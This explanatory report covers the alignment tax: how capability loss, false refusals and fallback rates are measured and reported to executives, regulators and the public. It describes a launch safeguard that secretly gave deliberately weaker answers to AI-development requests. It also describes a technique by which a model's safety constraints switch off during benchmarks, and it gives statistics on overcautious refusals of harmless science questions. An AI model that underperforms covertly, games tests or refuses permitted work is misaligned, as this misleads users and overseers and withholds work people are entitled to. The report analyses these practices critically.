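# Reporting the cost of AI safety to executives, regulators and the public

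## What the alignment tax is and who needs to know it

The alignment tax, also called the safety tax, is the total extra cost of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe, compared with building and running the same system without the safety work. Some people in the field dislike the word "tax" because it makes safety sound like a pure loss. The costs include staff time, computing power, later releases, harmless requests that the product refuses, and sometimes a product that does useful work less well. Engineers track these costs in test scores and processor hours. Most of the people who decide how much safety work to fund, whether to require it, or whether to rely on the result are not engineers, and they need the costs reported in another form.

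A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules that a programmer writes. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge. Safety training then teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and behave as its developers intend. Many companies also add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers for misuse while the product is running. All of this takes computing power, so companies need time on specialised chips and electricity to run them. A company pays to train a model once but pays to run it for every request, so a safeguard that adds a little work to each request can cost more in total than an expensive round of training.

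### Where the term comes from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) imagined two projects to build a very advanced AI, with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25 percent chance of producing an aligned system, roughly one that does what people want of it. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that the careful project would take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. Yudkowsky argued largely by analogy with space probes that nobody can repair after launch, nuclear plants that must not melt down, and NASA software that was almost free of bugs but, by Yudkowsky's account, cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. These comparisons make some delay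 plausible, but they do not measure it for AI, so the 50 percent figure is a judgement.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. The published version followed in April 2020. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its operator wants and one that is simply as competent as possible. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* summarizes the two responses Christiano distinguished. Developers can pay the tax, either because someone persuades them individually or because they coordinate, or researchers can reduce it by advancing the kinds of system that are easier to align or finding cheaper ways to align the others. Telling a board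 or a ministry what safety costs mostly concerns the first response, since it is usually part of asking them to pay.

If the alignment tax is zero, the safe version of a system works as well as the unsafe one, costs the same and is ready on the same day, so nobody has a reason to release the unsafe one. If the tax is as high as possible, making the system safe destroys everything it was good for, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none. The LessWrong forum's entry *alignment tax* puts the likely tax somewhere between these extremes, which is why its size is worth measuring.

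In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether an alignment method reduced their models' performance. They placed a long prompt, made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, before the models' input and ran the same tests with and without it. On programming tests, the prompt hurt small models and helped large ones, so they wrote of "taxes/bonuses", but they warned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance. They also defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Under that definition, a model that refuses a harmless request falls short of alignment, so the refusal is a defect in the safety work as well as a cost of it.

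Around the turn of 2023 Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, gave the cost its best-known subdivision. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates them by what the developer loses:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is effort and expense, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate a model's answers.
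- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes much the same distinction, between performance, cost and date. Leike gave rough estimates from OpenAI's experience. Developing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, cost perhaps 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time Leike wrote, the team could do the same work in three because it could reuse code and data. Leike did not expect that saving to continue indefinitely, since more capable models will at some point need different techniques.

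Test scores, dollars and months can't be added together. For performance, Leike got around this by measuring how much extra computing power the safer model needs to get back to the old level. If it must attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, it needs twice the computing power, so the tax is 100 percent. In Leike's other example, a model needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks, and Leike puts the tax at 40 percent. Counting only the extra attempts, as in the first example, gives three for every ten tasks, or 30 percent. The error is small, but it shows how easily a writer can confuse the total computing power with the extra, even just after defining the term.

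### Baselines, and gross and net cost

Each of these figures is a difference from a baseline, so it depends on which baseline is used. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives a typical formal definition: the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score on the same tests afterwards. A model that goes from 80 to 76 has an alignment tax of four points.

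A model before safety training isn't quite a neutral baseline for measuring the alignment tax, because a model fresh from pretraining is a poor product. According to Leike, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, so alignment looks like a gain by that comparison. But much of the gain came from teaching the model to follow instructions, which a company with no interest in safety would also have done. Such a company would sell a helpful model without restrictions, and Leike acknowledged that the customers' preference left out the effect of content restrictions, which may have drawbacks of their own. For someone deciding whether to ship a particular safeguard, the useful baseline is the finished product without that safeguard.

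The level of safety matters as much as the starting point. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the burden of alignment as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting state to a fixed safety target. Everyday discussion of cost tends to leave out the target. The quickest way to cut the alignment tax is to do less safety work. A company that loosens its classifier will report a lower cost, and unless it also reports the level of safety, the drop looks like better engineering. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, similarly concludes that safety and usefulness need to be measured together, because it finds that studies of the tax measure different things.

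The costs described so far are gross costs, meaning what the company or the product loses because of the safety work. Net cost is gross cost minus the harm the work prevents. Suppose a classifier costs $20 million a year and prevents an average of $15 million in harm a year. Its gross cost is $20 million and its net cost is $5 million. If it prevents $30 million in harm instead, its net cost is minus $10 million and society is better off with it. The company may not be better off, because much of that harm would have fallen on other people.

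Net cost is the better guide to whether a precaution is worth having, but it is much harder to establish. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows how much it can vary. In this economic model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger systems, and the cost of extra safety research is the service that customers lose. If development at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a safety programme that uses computing power taken from customers lowers the chance by 24 percentage points, to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, a programme with the same limit on lost service lowers it by 11 points, to 14 percent. These results come from a simulation with assumed inputs, and nobody knows which starting figure is nearer the truth.

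The value of precautions is somewhat easier to see in hindsight. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*, an online essay, suggests that YouTube, Microsoft and Amazon probably wish they had paid for more precautions in some of their AI systems, if only to avoid the bad press. The essay points out that before a release, it is easier to picture a faster rival or a precaution that proves unnecessary.

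### Who has to decide what

Executives decide budgets and releases. Their choices about safety are usually incremental, such as whether to fund one more team, add one more classifier or hold a product back for another month, so they need to know what the next step would cost and roughly how much safety it would add. Competition affects all of these choices. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can switch suppliers easily. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though the products also differed in other ways. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) found that industry insiders thought the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. These views don't measure the tax, but executives act on such beliefs.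 Ease of adoption also matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes both lost capability and the difficulty of fitting a technique into existing work in its "safety tax", and predicts that developers will favour techniques that score low on both.

A regulator has to judge whether a duty is proportionate and whether companies have met it. To judge whether it is proportionate, the regulator has to compare its cost with the harm it avoids. The regulator also needs evidence about the safeguards themselves to judge whether companies have met the duty, because high spending does not prove that the safeguards work. The cost a company quotes can be accurate for that company acting alone and still overstate the cost of a rule for everyone. Part of that cost comes from losing customers to less careful rivals, and this loss shrinks if the rule binds the rivals too.

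Investors want to know what the company is worth. A safeguard that adds to the cost of every request affects that value differently from a one-off development cost, even if both cost the same this year, because the safeguard's cost grows with sales. Investors also care about the lawsuits, bans and lost customers that the spending may prevent.

Members of the public decide whether to trust a product and use it. They experience the alignment tax as refused questions, slower answers or higher prices. They need to know what protection they get in return, and have little use for the company's budget. People who never use the product may still be harmed if it goes wrong.

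### Four tests of a meaningful measure

These decisions, and the trouble with baselines, suggest four tests for any measure of what safety costs.

1. It has a stated baseline. The audience can see what the system is being compared with, and how safe it is on each side of the comparison.
2. It comes in a unit the audience understands. Points on a programming test mean something to an engineer; a board thinks in money and months, and a customer in failed requests.
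3. It bears on the audience's decision. Some plausible value of the figure would lead them to choose differently.
4. It resists manipulation. The company cannot improve the figure without making safety cheaper or the system safer.

A measure can pass these tests for one audience and fail them for another. The third test also depends on how the system is used. Leike feared that a 10 percent tax could sink a commercial product, but he thought a model doing automated alignment research might tolerate a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times, because it would not be competing for customers. The fourth test is a matter of degree. Canale offers three ways to measure the burden of alignment (failures found, effort needed to reach the target, and capability lost) and notes a blind spot in each, such as a weak search for failures or a narrow set of capability tests. Anyone who wants a flattering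 number can exploit these blind spots.

Suppose a chief executive tells the board, "Safety costs us 5%." The directors could reasonably take this to mean any of the following.

| What the 5% might be | Compared with | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lower score on a general knowledge test | The model before safety training | Engineers choosing a training method |
| Extra computing power for each request | The same product without its classifier | Investors estimating profit margins |
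| A share of development spending | The whole budget for the model | Executives planning the next budget |
| A longer wait before release | A schedule without safety work | Executives setting a launch date |
| Harmless requests refused | A product that refuses none of them | Customers choosing a product |

The sentence gives no baseline and doesn't specify what the percentage is a percentage of. Even if it refers to a test score, it is ambiguous. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, advises developers to stop training when the tax passes an acceptable limit, typically a 2 to 5 percent drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A 5 percent drop from a score of 80 could mean a fall to 76 or, if the writer meant percentage points, to 75.

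The figure also doesn't help the board decide anything. It covers safety as a whole, while the directors may be voting on one more safeguard or a month's delay. It also leaves out the harm avoided, so the board can't tell whether a 5 percent loss is worthwhile. The company could easily lower the figure by picking a more favorable test, moving safety staff into another department's budget or loosening the classifier. The same handbook describes, strictly as a research technique, a model whose safety constraints switch off during benchmark tests. If the company used that technique in a report to the board, the measured loss would fall close to zero while customers went on using the constrained version.

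## Loss of capability compared with a model without safety training

Most published figures for the alignment tax follow the before-and-after definition given earlier:

*capability loss = score before safety training − score after safety training*

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* writes this loss of capability as Φ(θpre; D) − Φ(θsafe; D). Here θpre and θsafe are the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without and with safety training. D is the set of tests, and Φ is the scoring rule, usually the percentage of correct answers. The tests and the scoring rule have to be the same in both terms, so that only the model changes. A positive result means the model lost ability, and a negative one means it gained some.

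*SAVeR2* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that cannot go below zero, so any improvement counts as no loss. This matters little with a single overall score, but applied test by test, it would overstate the loss. A model that loses five points on one test and gains five on another would show an average loss of 2.5 points, although its average score hasn't changed. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides the capability lost by the safety gained. This ratio is useful for comparing training methods because a method can't score well simply by doing very little safety training.

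### Which model counts as "before"

A company that reports a capability loss could be using any of four baselines.

| Baseline | What else the difference includes | Who can usually test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The raw pretrained model | Learning to follow instructions | The developer |
| The same model trained only to be helpful | Little else | The developer |
| Last year's product | A year of other improvements | Anyone who kept the old results |
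| A competitor's product | Every other difference between the companies | Anyone |

A model trained only to be helpful is the best baseline for isolating the capability lost to safety training. Anthropic's researchers made such models for *Constitutional AI* (2022), using people's judgements of helpfulness alone, and then trained them to be harmless as well. Outsiders can seldom repeat the comparison. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) points out that companies withhold their helpful-only models, and that even these may have had some safety training. Raw pretrained models are poor substitutes because they often fail to hold a coherent conversation.

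Academic papers therefore tend to start from a finished model whose parameters anyone can download. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* defines the alignment tax relative to a pretrained model, but its experiments begin with models that Meta and Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Its results measure the capability lost to additional safety training, not to safety training as a whole.

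Comparing a model with a competitor's product is easy but reveals almost nothing about how much capability the model lost through safety training. Sun and colleagues gave safety training to DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell from 86.63 to 85.29, a loss of 1.34 points. The safer model trails Alibaba's Qwen3-235B by 2.52 points and leads Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.79. A company could truthfully report any of these three numbers, but the last two mostly reflect differences in how the companies built their models, and both rivals had also had safety training.

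### Early results on small and large models

The best-known early measurement comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI trained GPT-3 on people's rankings of its answers, and its scores fell on two reading comprehension tests, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the later training reduced all four losses. The passage-ending score rose above GPT-3's, but the other three stayed below.

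In 85 percent of comparisons, people nevertheless preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. Classification and question answering, which such tests favour, made up about 18 percent of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. A model's test scores can therefore fall even as it becomes a better product. InstructGPT is also a weak example of capability lost to safety training in the narrow sense, because it was not trained to be harmless, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

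Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained models of several sizes for harmlessness and compared each with its raw version on seven tests. The small models did worse after training, a loss of capability the researchers called a "severe" alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than their raw versions when the prompt contained only the question, and about equally well when it also contained worked examples. The researchers concluded that alignment training causes essentially no loss of capability in large models, and warned that anyone who studied only small models could reach the wrong conclusion about large ones.

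The trained model's advantage disappeared once the raw model was given worked examples, which show it what kind of answer the tester wants. The training therefore probably made the large models more ready to use what they already knew, without adding to their knowledge. Because the baseline was the raw model, this benefit could also have hidden a small loss from the harmlessness training.

### Reasoning models

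Researchers found larger losses in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with refusals. One set of examples, SafeChain, had long reasoning before each refusal, and the other, DirectRefusal, had only a short fixed thought. They then tested the model on mathematics and science, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions. The scores are percentages.

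| Version | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (advanced science) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model, before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

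Safety training with SafeChain lowered the model's average score by 7 points and halved its harmful answers. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average score by 31 points, leaving the model worse than it was before it was trained to reason. A different baseline can also make the loss look like a gain. The SafeChain version scores almost 16 points higher than the older model, so a company could announce that its new model is more capable than the last one without mentioning the 7-point loss.

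The trade-off between safety and ability varied by model. On a second reasoning model, made by DeepSeek, SafeChain lowered the science test score by only 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. On a third, LIMO, it lowered the score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

Huang and colleagues describe their procedure as a simplified version of how companies build such models. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips and came after all the other training. DeepSeek, by contrast, has described a final stage that trains for harmlessness and reasoning together. The experiment is good evidence that a crude method can greatly reduce a model's capability, but weaker evidence about how much capability a careful developer loses.

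### Methods that reduce the loss

Several groups have since tried to make models safer without this loss of capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes attempts to build better safety examples and to freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Other methods change the training steps themselves. Each step adjusts the parameters slightly to improve performance on the training examples, but an adjustment that makes a model safer can also make it worse at mathematics.

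*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a small sample of general tasks to estimate which directions of change in a model affect its general ability, then removes the part of each safety update that lies along them. Ordinary safety training in two stages reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a test of following instructions from 64.33 to 51.94. With the correction, the score was 63.96. On MMLU, however, the corrected model scored 70.64, below both the original (73.50) and the model with ordinary safety training (72.14). In a one-stage version of the experiment, training took 2 hours 56 minutes with the correction and 1 hour 49 minutes without it. The paper's headline figure, an average gain that rises from 33.98 to 42.74 percent, combines improvements in safety with changes in ability, so a reader who took it for a measure of capability would be badly misled.

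Cai and colleagues looked for the source of the loss in the model's attention heads, small components that control which earlier words a model draws on as it writes. They estimated how strongly safety training and general ability conflict in each head, then trained only the quarter of heads with the least conflict. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary safety training cut average ability from 66.10 to 36.78, while the selective method left it at 61.34 with slightly better safety. By their ratio, the model lost about 0.19 points of ability per point of safety gained, compared with about 1.25 under ordinary training.

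Most of that improvement didn't depend on finding the right heads, though. When Cai and colleagues trained a random quarter of the heads, the Llama model kept an average of 57.81. On a Qwen model, the selective method preserved much more ability than ordinary training (73.29 against 49.91), but some of this apparent advantage came from a lower level of safety (81.50 against 88.67).

Sun and colleagues also correct the direction of training steps, and they report some of the smallest losses. Average ability rose from 45.94 to 47.39 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.50 to 64.82 in one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.35 to 73.84 in one with 14 billion. Other methods they tested lowered the largest model's average by up to 9 points. Safety improved greatly in all three models, so safety training can leave average ability almost unchanged. Some losses are not visible in these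 averages. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped 6 points on one of its two programming tests, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.67 to 47.67 percent, which ordinary ability tests are not designed to detect. A separate version, also trained to answer harmless requests that look harmful, refused 22.33 percent and was slightly less safe.

*Alignment Pretraining* intervenes much earlier, by adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well to the text on which a 6.9-billion-parameter model was first trained. These documents made up about 1 percent of that text. After the usual later training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of test scenarios, compared with 34 percent for a model trained without the documents. It averaged 45 percent on seven ability tests, compared with 49 percent for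 the other model. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining lowered the average by 2 points instead of 4.

This is an unusually good baseline because both models went through the same later safety training and differ mainly in the added documents. The comparison shows how much capability is lost by adding one precaution, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to adopt it. But each model took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so the researchers trained only one of each kind and can't say how much of a 2-to-4-point difference is due to chance.

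### Differences between languages

Nearly all of these tests are in English. Yoon and colleagues asked whether people who use other languages lose more. They had no access to helpful-only models, so they took four open models and made substitutes by removing the internal signal that leads each one to refuse. They gave both versions of each model 300 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a running program, in each of six languages. Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. In the results below, 50 means the two versions did equally well, and a higher number means the judge favoured the version without safety training.

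| Model | English | Average of five other languages | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4 | 39.3 | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues write that safety training "consistently" reduces capability more for users of languages other than English. This is too strong, because the pattern clearly holds for only two of the four models. They attribute the opposite result for Qwen3 to its safety training not taking effect outside English. Their own test with harmful prompts gives this explanation limited support, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers more often in Korean (10.2 percent) than in English (6.7 percent), but less often in Chinese (3.5 percent).

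The numbers for Gemma and Qwen2.5 are also below 50 in both columns, so the judge found the safety-trained versions more helpful overall. Removing the refusal signal slightly damages a model, which may partly explain this result. The study is better evidence about differences between languages than about the absolute size of the capability loss.

Those differences are still large enough to matter. A company that tested Gemma only in English would miss a gap of 19 points. One that tested it in every language but only on ordinary tasks might miss it too, because when Yoon and colleagues used ordinary prompts, Gemma's gap shrank to 6.2 points and Qwen2.5's disappeared. Refusals explained most of the gap only on the hardest set of prompts. On the others, the safety-trained models usually answered but gave fewer practical steps and covered the task less completely, so a count of refusals would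 miss the loss.

### Whether the results apply to the largest commercial models

Losses are probably smaller in the largest commercial models than in most of these experiments, for two reasons. First, Bai and colleagues found that the loss disappeared as models grew, and Sun and colleagues found a loss of only 1.34 points in a model with 671 billion parameters. Second, commercial developers can mix safety training into the rest of a model's training, while many academic experiments add it briefly at the end.

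The evidence from the 671-billion-parameter model is thin, however, because MMLU is the only test of general ability that Sun and colleagues report for it. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, ordinary safety training lowered Qwen's MMLU score only slightly, from 68.63 to 67.81, but lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 91.0 to 24.2. MMLU is multiple choice, while the mathematics test requires the model to work out an answer. A developer who wanted to report a small loss of capability could choose MMLU and leave out the mathematics test.

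Small differences are also hard to interpret when scores are near the top of a benchmark's range. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. None of the experiments here measures performance on long, multi-step tasks.

A loss of 31 points is therefore a poor guess for a leading commercial model, and a loss of a few points or less on ordinary tests seems more likely. Outsiders can't confirm this because only the companies have the baselines. A company could largely settle this for its own model by publishing scores for both the helpful-only version and the finished product, on several kinds of test and in several languages.

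### Turning a score into tasks or months

A loss of "4.2 points on MATH-500" is of little use to a director or a customer. A report can instead give the number of tasks that fail out of every hundred the model would have completed without safety training. This number is the loss divided by the score before safety training, multiplied by 100.

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the reasoning model solved 458 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 (91.6 percent) before safety training and 437 (87.4 percent) after SafeChain. The 21 lost problems are 4.6 percent of the original 458, so the safer model fails about 5 of every 100 problems that the original would have solved.

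This is easy to understand, but it can mislead in several ways.

- The same result supports very different headlines. Failures rose from 42 to 63, so a critic could say that safety training increased failures by half.
- The 21 problems are a net figure. The safer model might have failed 40 that the original solved and solved 19 that the original failed. Only results for each problem would show this.
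- Chance can produce small differences. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the fall from 40 to 30 percent in the same experiment is a matter of three. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.
- Exam problems aren't customers' tasks. If a job needed ten steps in a row, each as hard as one of these problems and with no chance to correct a mistake, the original model would finish about 42 jobs in 100 and the safer one about 26.

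The other translation is the number of months by which the safer model trails. This is the capability loss divided by the rate at which models have been improving. The score on MATH-500 rose by 26.4 points between the older model and the reasoning model. If this took six months, the rate was 4.4 points a month, and a loss of 4.2 points puts the safer model about one month behind.

Stating the loss in months suits executives, who already think in months, and conveys how soon ordinary progress might make up for it. But the figure depends heavily on the test. Assuming again that the improvement took six months, the safer model is 2.3 months behind on GPQA and 2.6 months behind on AIME. If the improvement took a year, every figure would double. Progress is also uneven, and a slowdown would make the same loss look larger. Listeners may also take "one month behind" to mean that safety work delayed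 the release by a month, which is a separate effect.

Neither translation includes the gain in safety. For the SafeChain model, a fuller statement would be that failures on these mathematics problems rose from about 8 to 13 per hundred, while harmful answers to harmful questions fell from about 60 to 31 per hundred.

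## Harmless requests refused or sent to a weaker model

A model can keep all its test scores and still become less useful if it or its safeguards refuse harmless requests. Customers notice these refusals more readily than a lost point on a mathematics exam. Refusals are also easy to report badly, because the same number can be a tiny percentage or an alarming one depending on the denominator the company chooses.

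A false refusal is a harmless request that the model or its safeguards refuse or block. The rate is

*false refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests*

The share of all traffic that the safeguards block is a different figure, because it includes the dangerous requests they were right to stop. It is also much easier to obtain, because software can count blocks automatically, while someone has to judge which blocked requests were harmless.

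### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its safeguard classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 95 | 5,000 | 5,095 |
| Answered | 5 | 994,900 | 994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The false refusal rate (0.5 percent) is almost equal to the share of traffic blocked (0.51 percent) because almost all the traffic is harmless. The company can truthfully report that 99.5 percent of harmless requests get through, while a critic can truthfully report that about 98 percent of the roughly 5,100 blocked requests are harmless.

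Harmless requests make up 98 percent of blocks mostly because harmful requests are so rare. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same classifier would block 9,500 of them along with 4,950 harmless ones, and the harmless share of blocks would drop to 34 percent. An honest customer would be just as likely to be blocked as before. With only 100 harmful requests, the classifier would have to wrongly flag about one harmless request in 10,500, instead of one in 200, for half of its blocks to be correct.

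So the share of blocked requests that are harmless is a poor measure of a classifier's quality, but it helps a company decide what to do after a flag. In the original example, the classifier flags about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one. At that ratio, automatically suspending accounts would be hard to defend, but sending the request to a weaker model might be acceptable.

### Requests, sessions, users and professions

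A rate per request looks smaller than a rate per session. If a session contains ten requests and each has a 0.5 percent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag in the session is about 5 percent. Over 20 sessions, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A company could therefore describe the same classifier as interrupting 0.5 percent of requests, 5 percent of sessions or 64 percent of users who have 20 sessions.

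The 64 percent figure is correct only if sessions are independent, meaning that an interruption in one doesn't make an interruption in the next more likely. But people tend to ask about the same subjects every day. At the other extreme, 5 percent of users might trigger the classifier in every session and everyone else never. The rate per session would still be 5 percent, but after 20 sessions only 5 percent of users would have been interrupted. They would have been interrupted 20 times each, and the product wouldn't work for them. A biologist deciding whether to subscribe needs the rate for biologists, which can't be worked out from either the 5 or the 64 percent figure.

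Averages over all sessions also improve when frustrated customers leave. Suppose the classifier interrupts 50 of 1,000 daily sessions, and the customers in 30 of those 50 stop using the product. The interruption rate then falls from 5 percent to 2.1 percent (20 of 970 sessions), even though the classifier hasn't changed.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests fell back to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. It acknowledged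 that it had tuned them cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests.

The 5 percent is the share of all sessions that were flagged, including real attempts at misuse. If such attempts are rare, most of the flagged sessions were harmless, but Anthropic did not say how many were.

How much a customer loses when a request falls back to Opus 4.8 depends on the baseline. The loss is the difference between the two models on that request if the baseline is Mythos 5, but very little if it is having only Opus 4.8, which would have answered anyway. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal, which is surely true for most questions. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that software using the API, the interface for developers, received a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback.

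One flag can also affect more than one request, so a count of flagged requests misses the later questions that the weaker model answers. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can set them off.

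### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 had a fourth safeguard at launch, against requests to help develop the most advanced language models. Anthropic worried that its model would speed up rivals who might not take similar precautions. Fable 5 gave these requests a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user, rather than refusing or switching models. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the disclosure was a paragraph in a 319-page document. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced.

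If "traffic" means requests, 0.03 percent is 300 in a million, but most of those would come from people who build AI models. They objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the covert limit "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Some critics were safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

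The next day Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The spokesperson added that users might see more false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags) while the company refined its classifiers. By June 11 Anthropic had rewritten the system card to describe an ordinary fallback to Opus. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely.

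Anthropic did not explain why false positives might rise. One plausible reason is that a visible block shows a determined evader which wording to change, so the classifier has to block a wider range of requests. Reported false positives would have risen anyway. Users who get a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed, the question was unclear or a safeguard interfered, so hidden limits produce few complaints that can be counted. A company that judged its safeguards by complaints or visible refusals would therefore see little harm from a hidden one. Outsiders also had no good way to check the 0.03 percent figure.

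### What outside testers found

Independent testers triggered the visible safeguards more often than Anthropic's figure of 5 percent of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8 percent of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported fallbacks on about 35 percent. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These results don't contradict Anthropic's figure, because the tests contain much more science than ordinary use does.

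Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall index barely differed, at 75.14 and 74.92 percent, so it doesn't show how much refusals could affect a chemist. On the science test GPQA Diamond, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18 to 55.56 percent and moved the model from second place to 94th. A customer with a fallback model would get results close to the higher score, while a developer without one would get results close to the lower score.

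A small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows the same concentration. It put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects in the MMLU exam. The classifier blocked 43 (36 percent). Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
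| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The author emphasizes that school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, but the gap was four questions and could be chance. Even 15 blocks out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of about 80 percent. The difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance. The 36 percent figure depends entirely on the choice of subjects, since it would have been 0 percent with mathematics alone and 100 percent with school biology alone.

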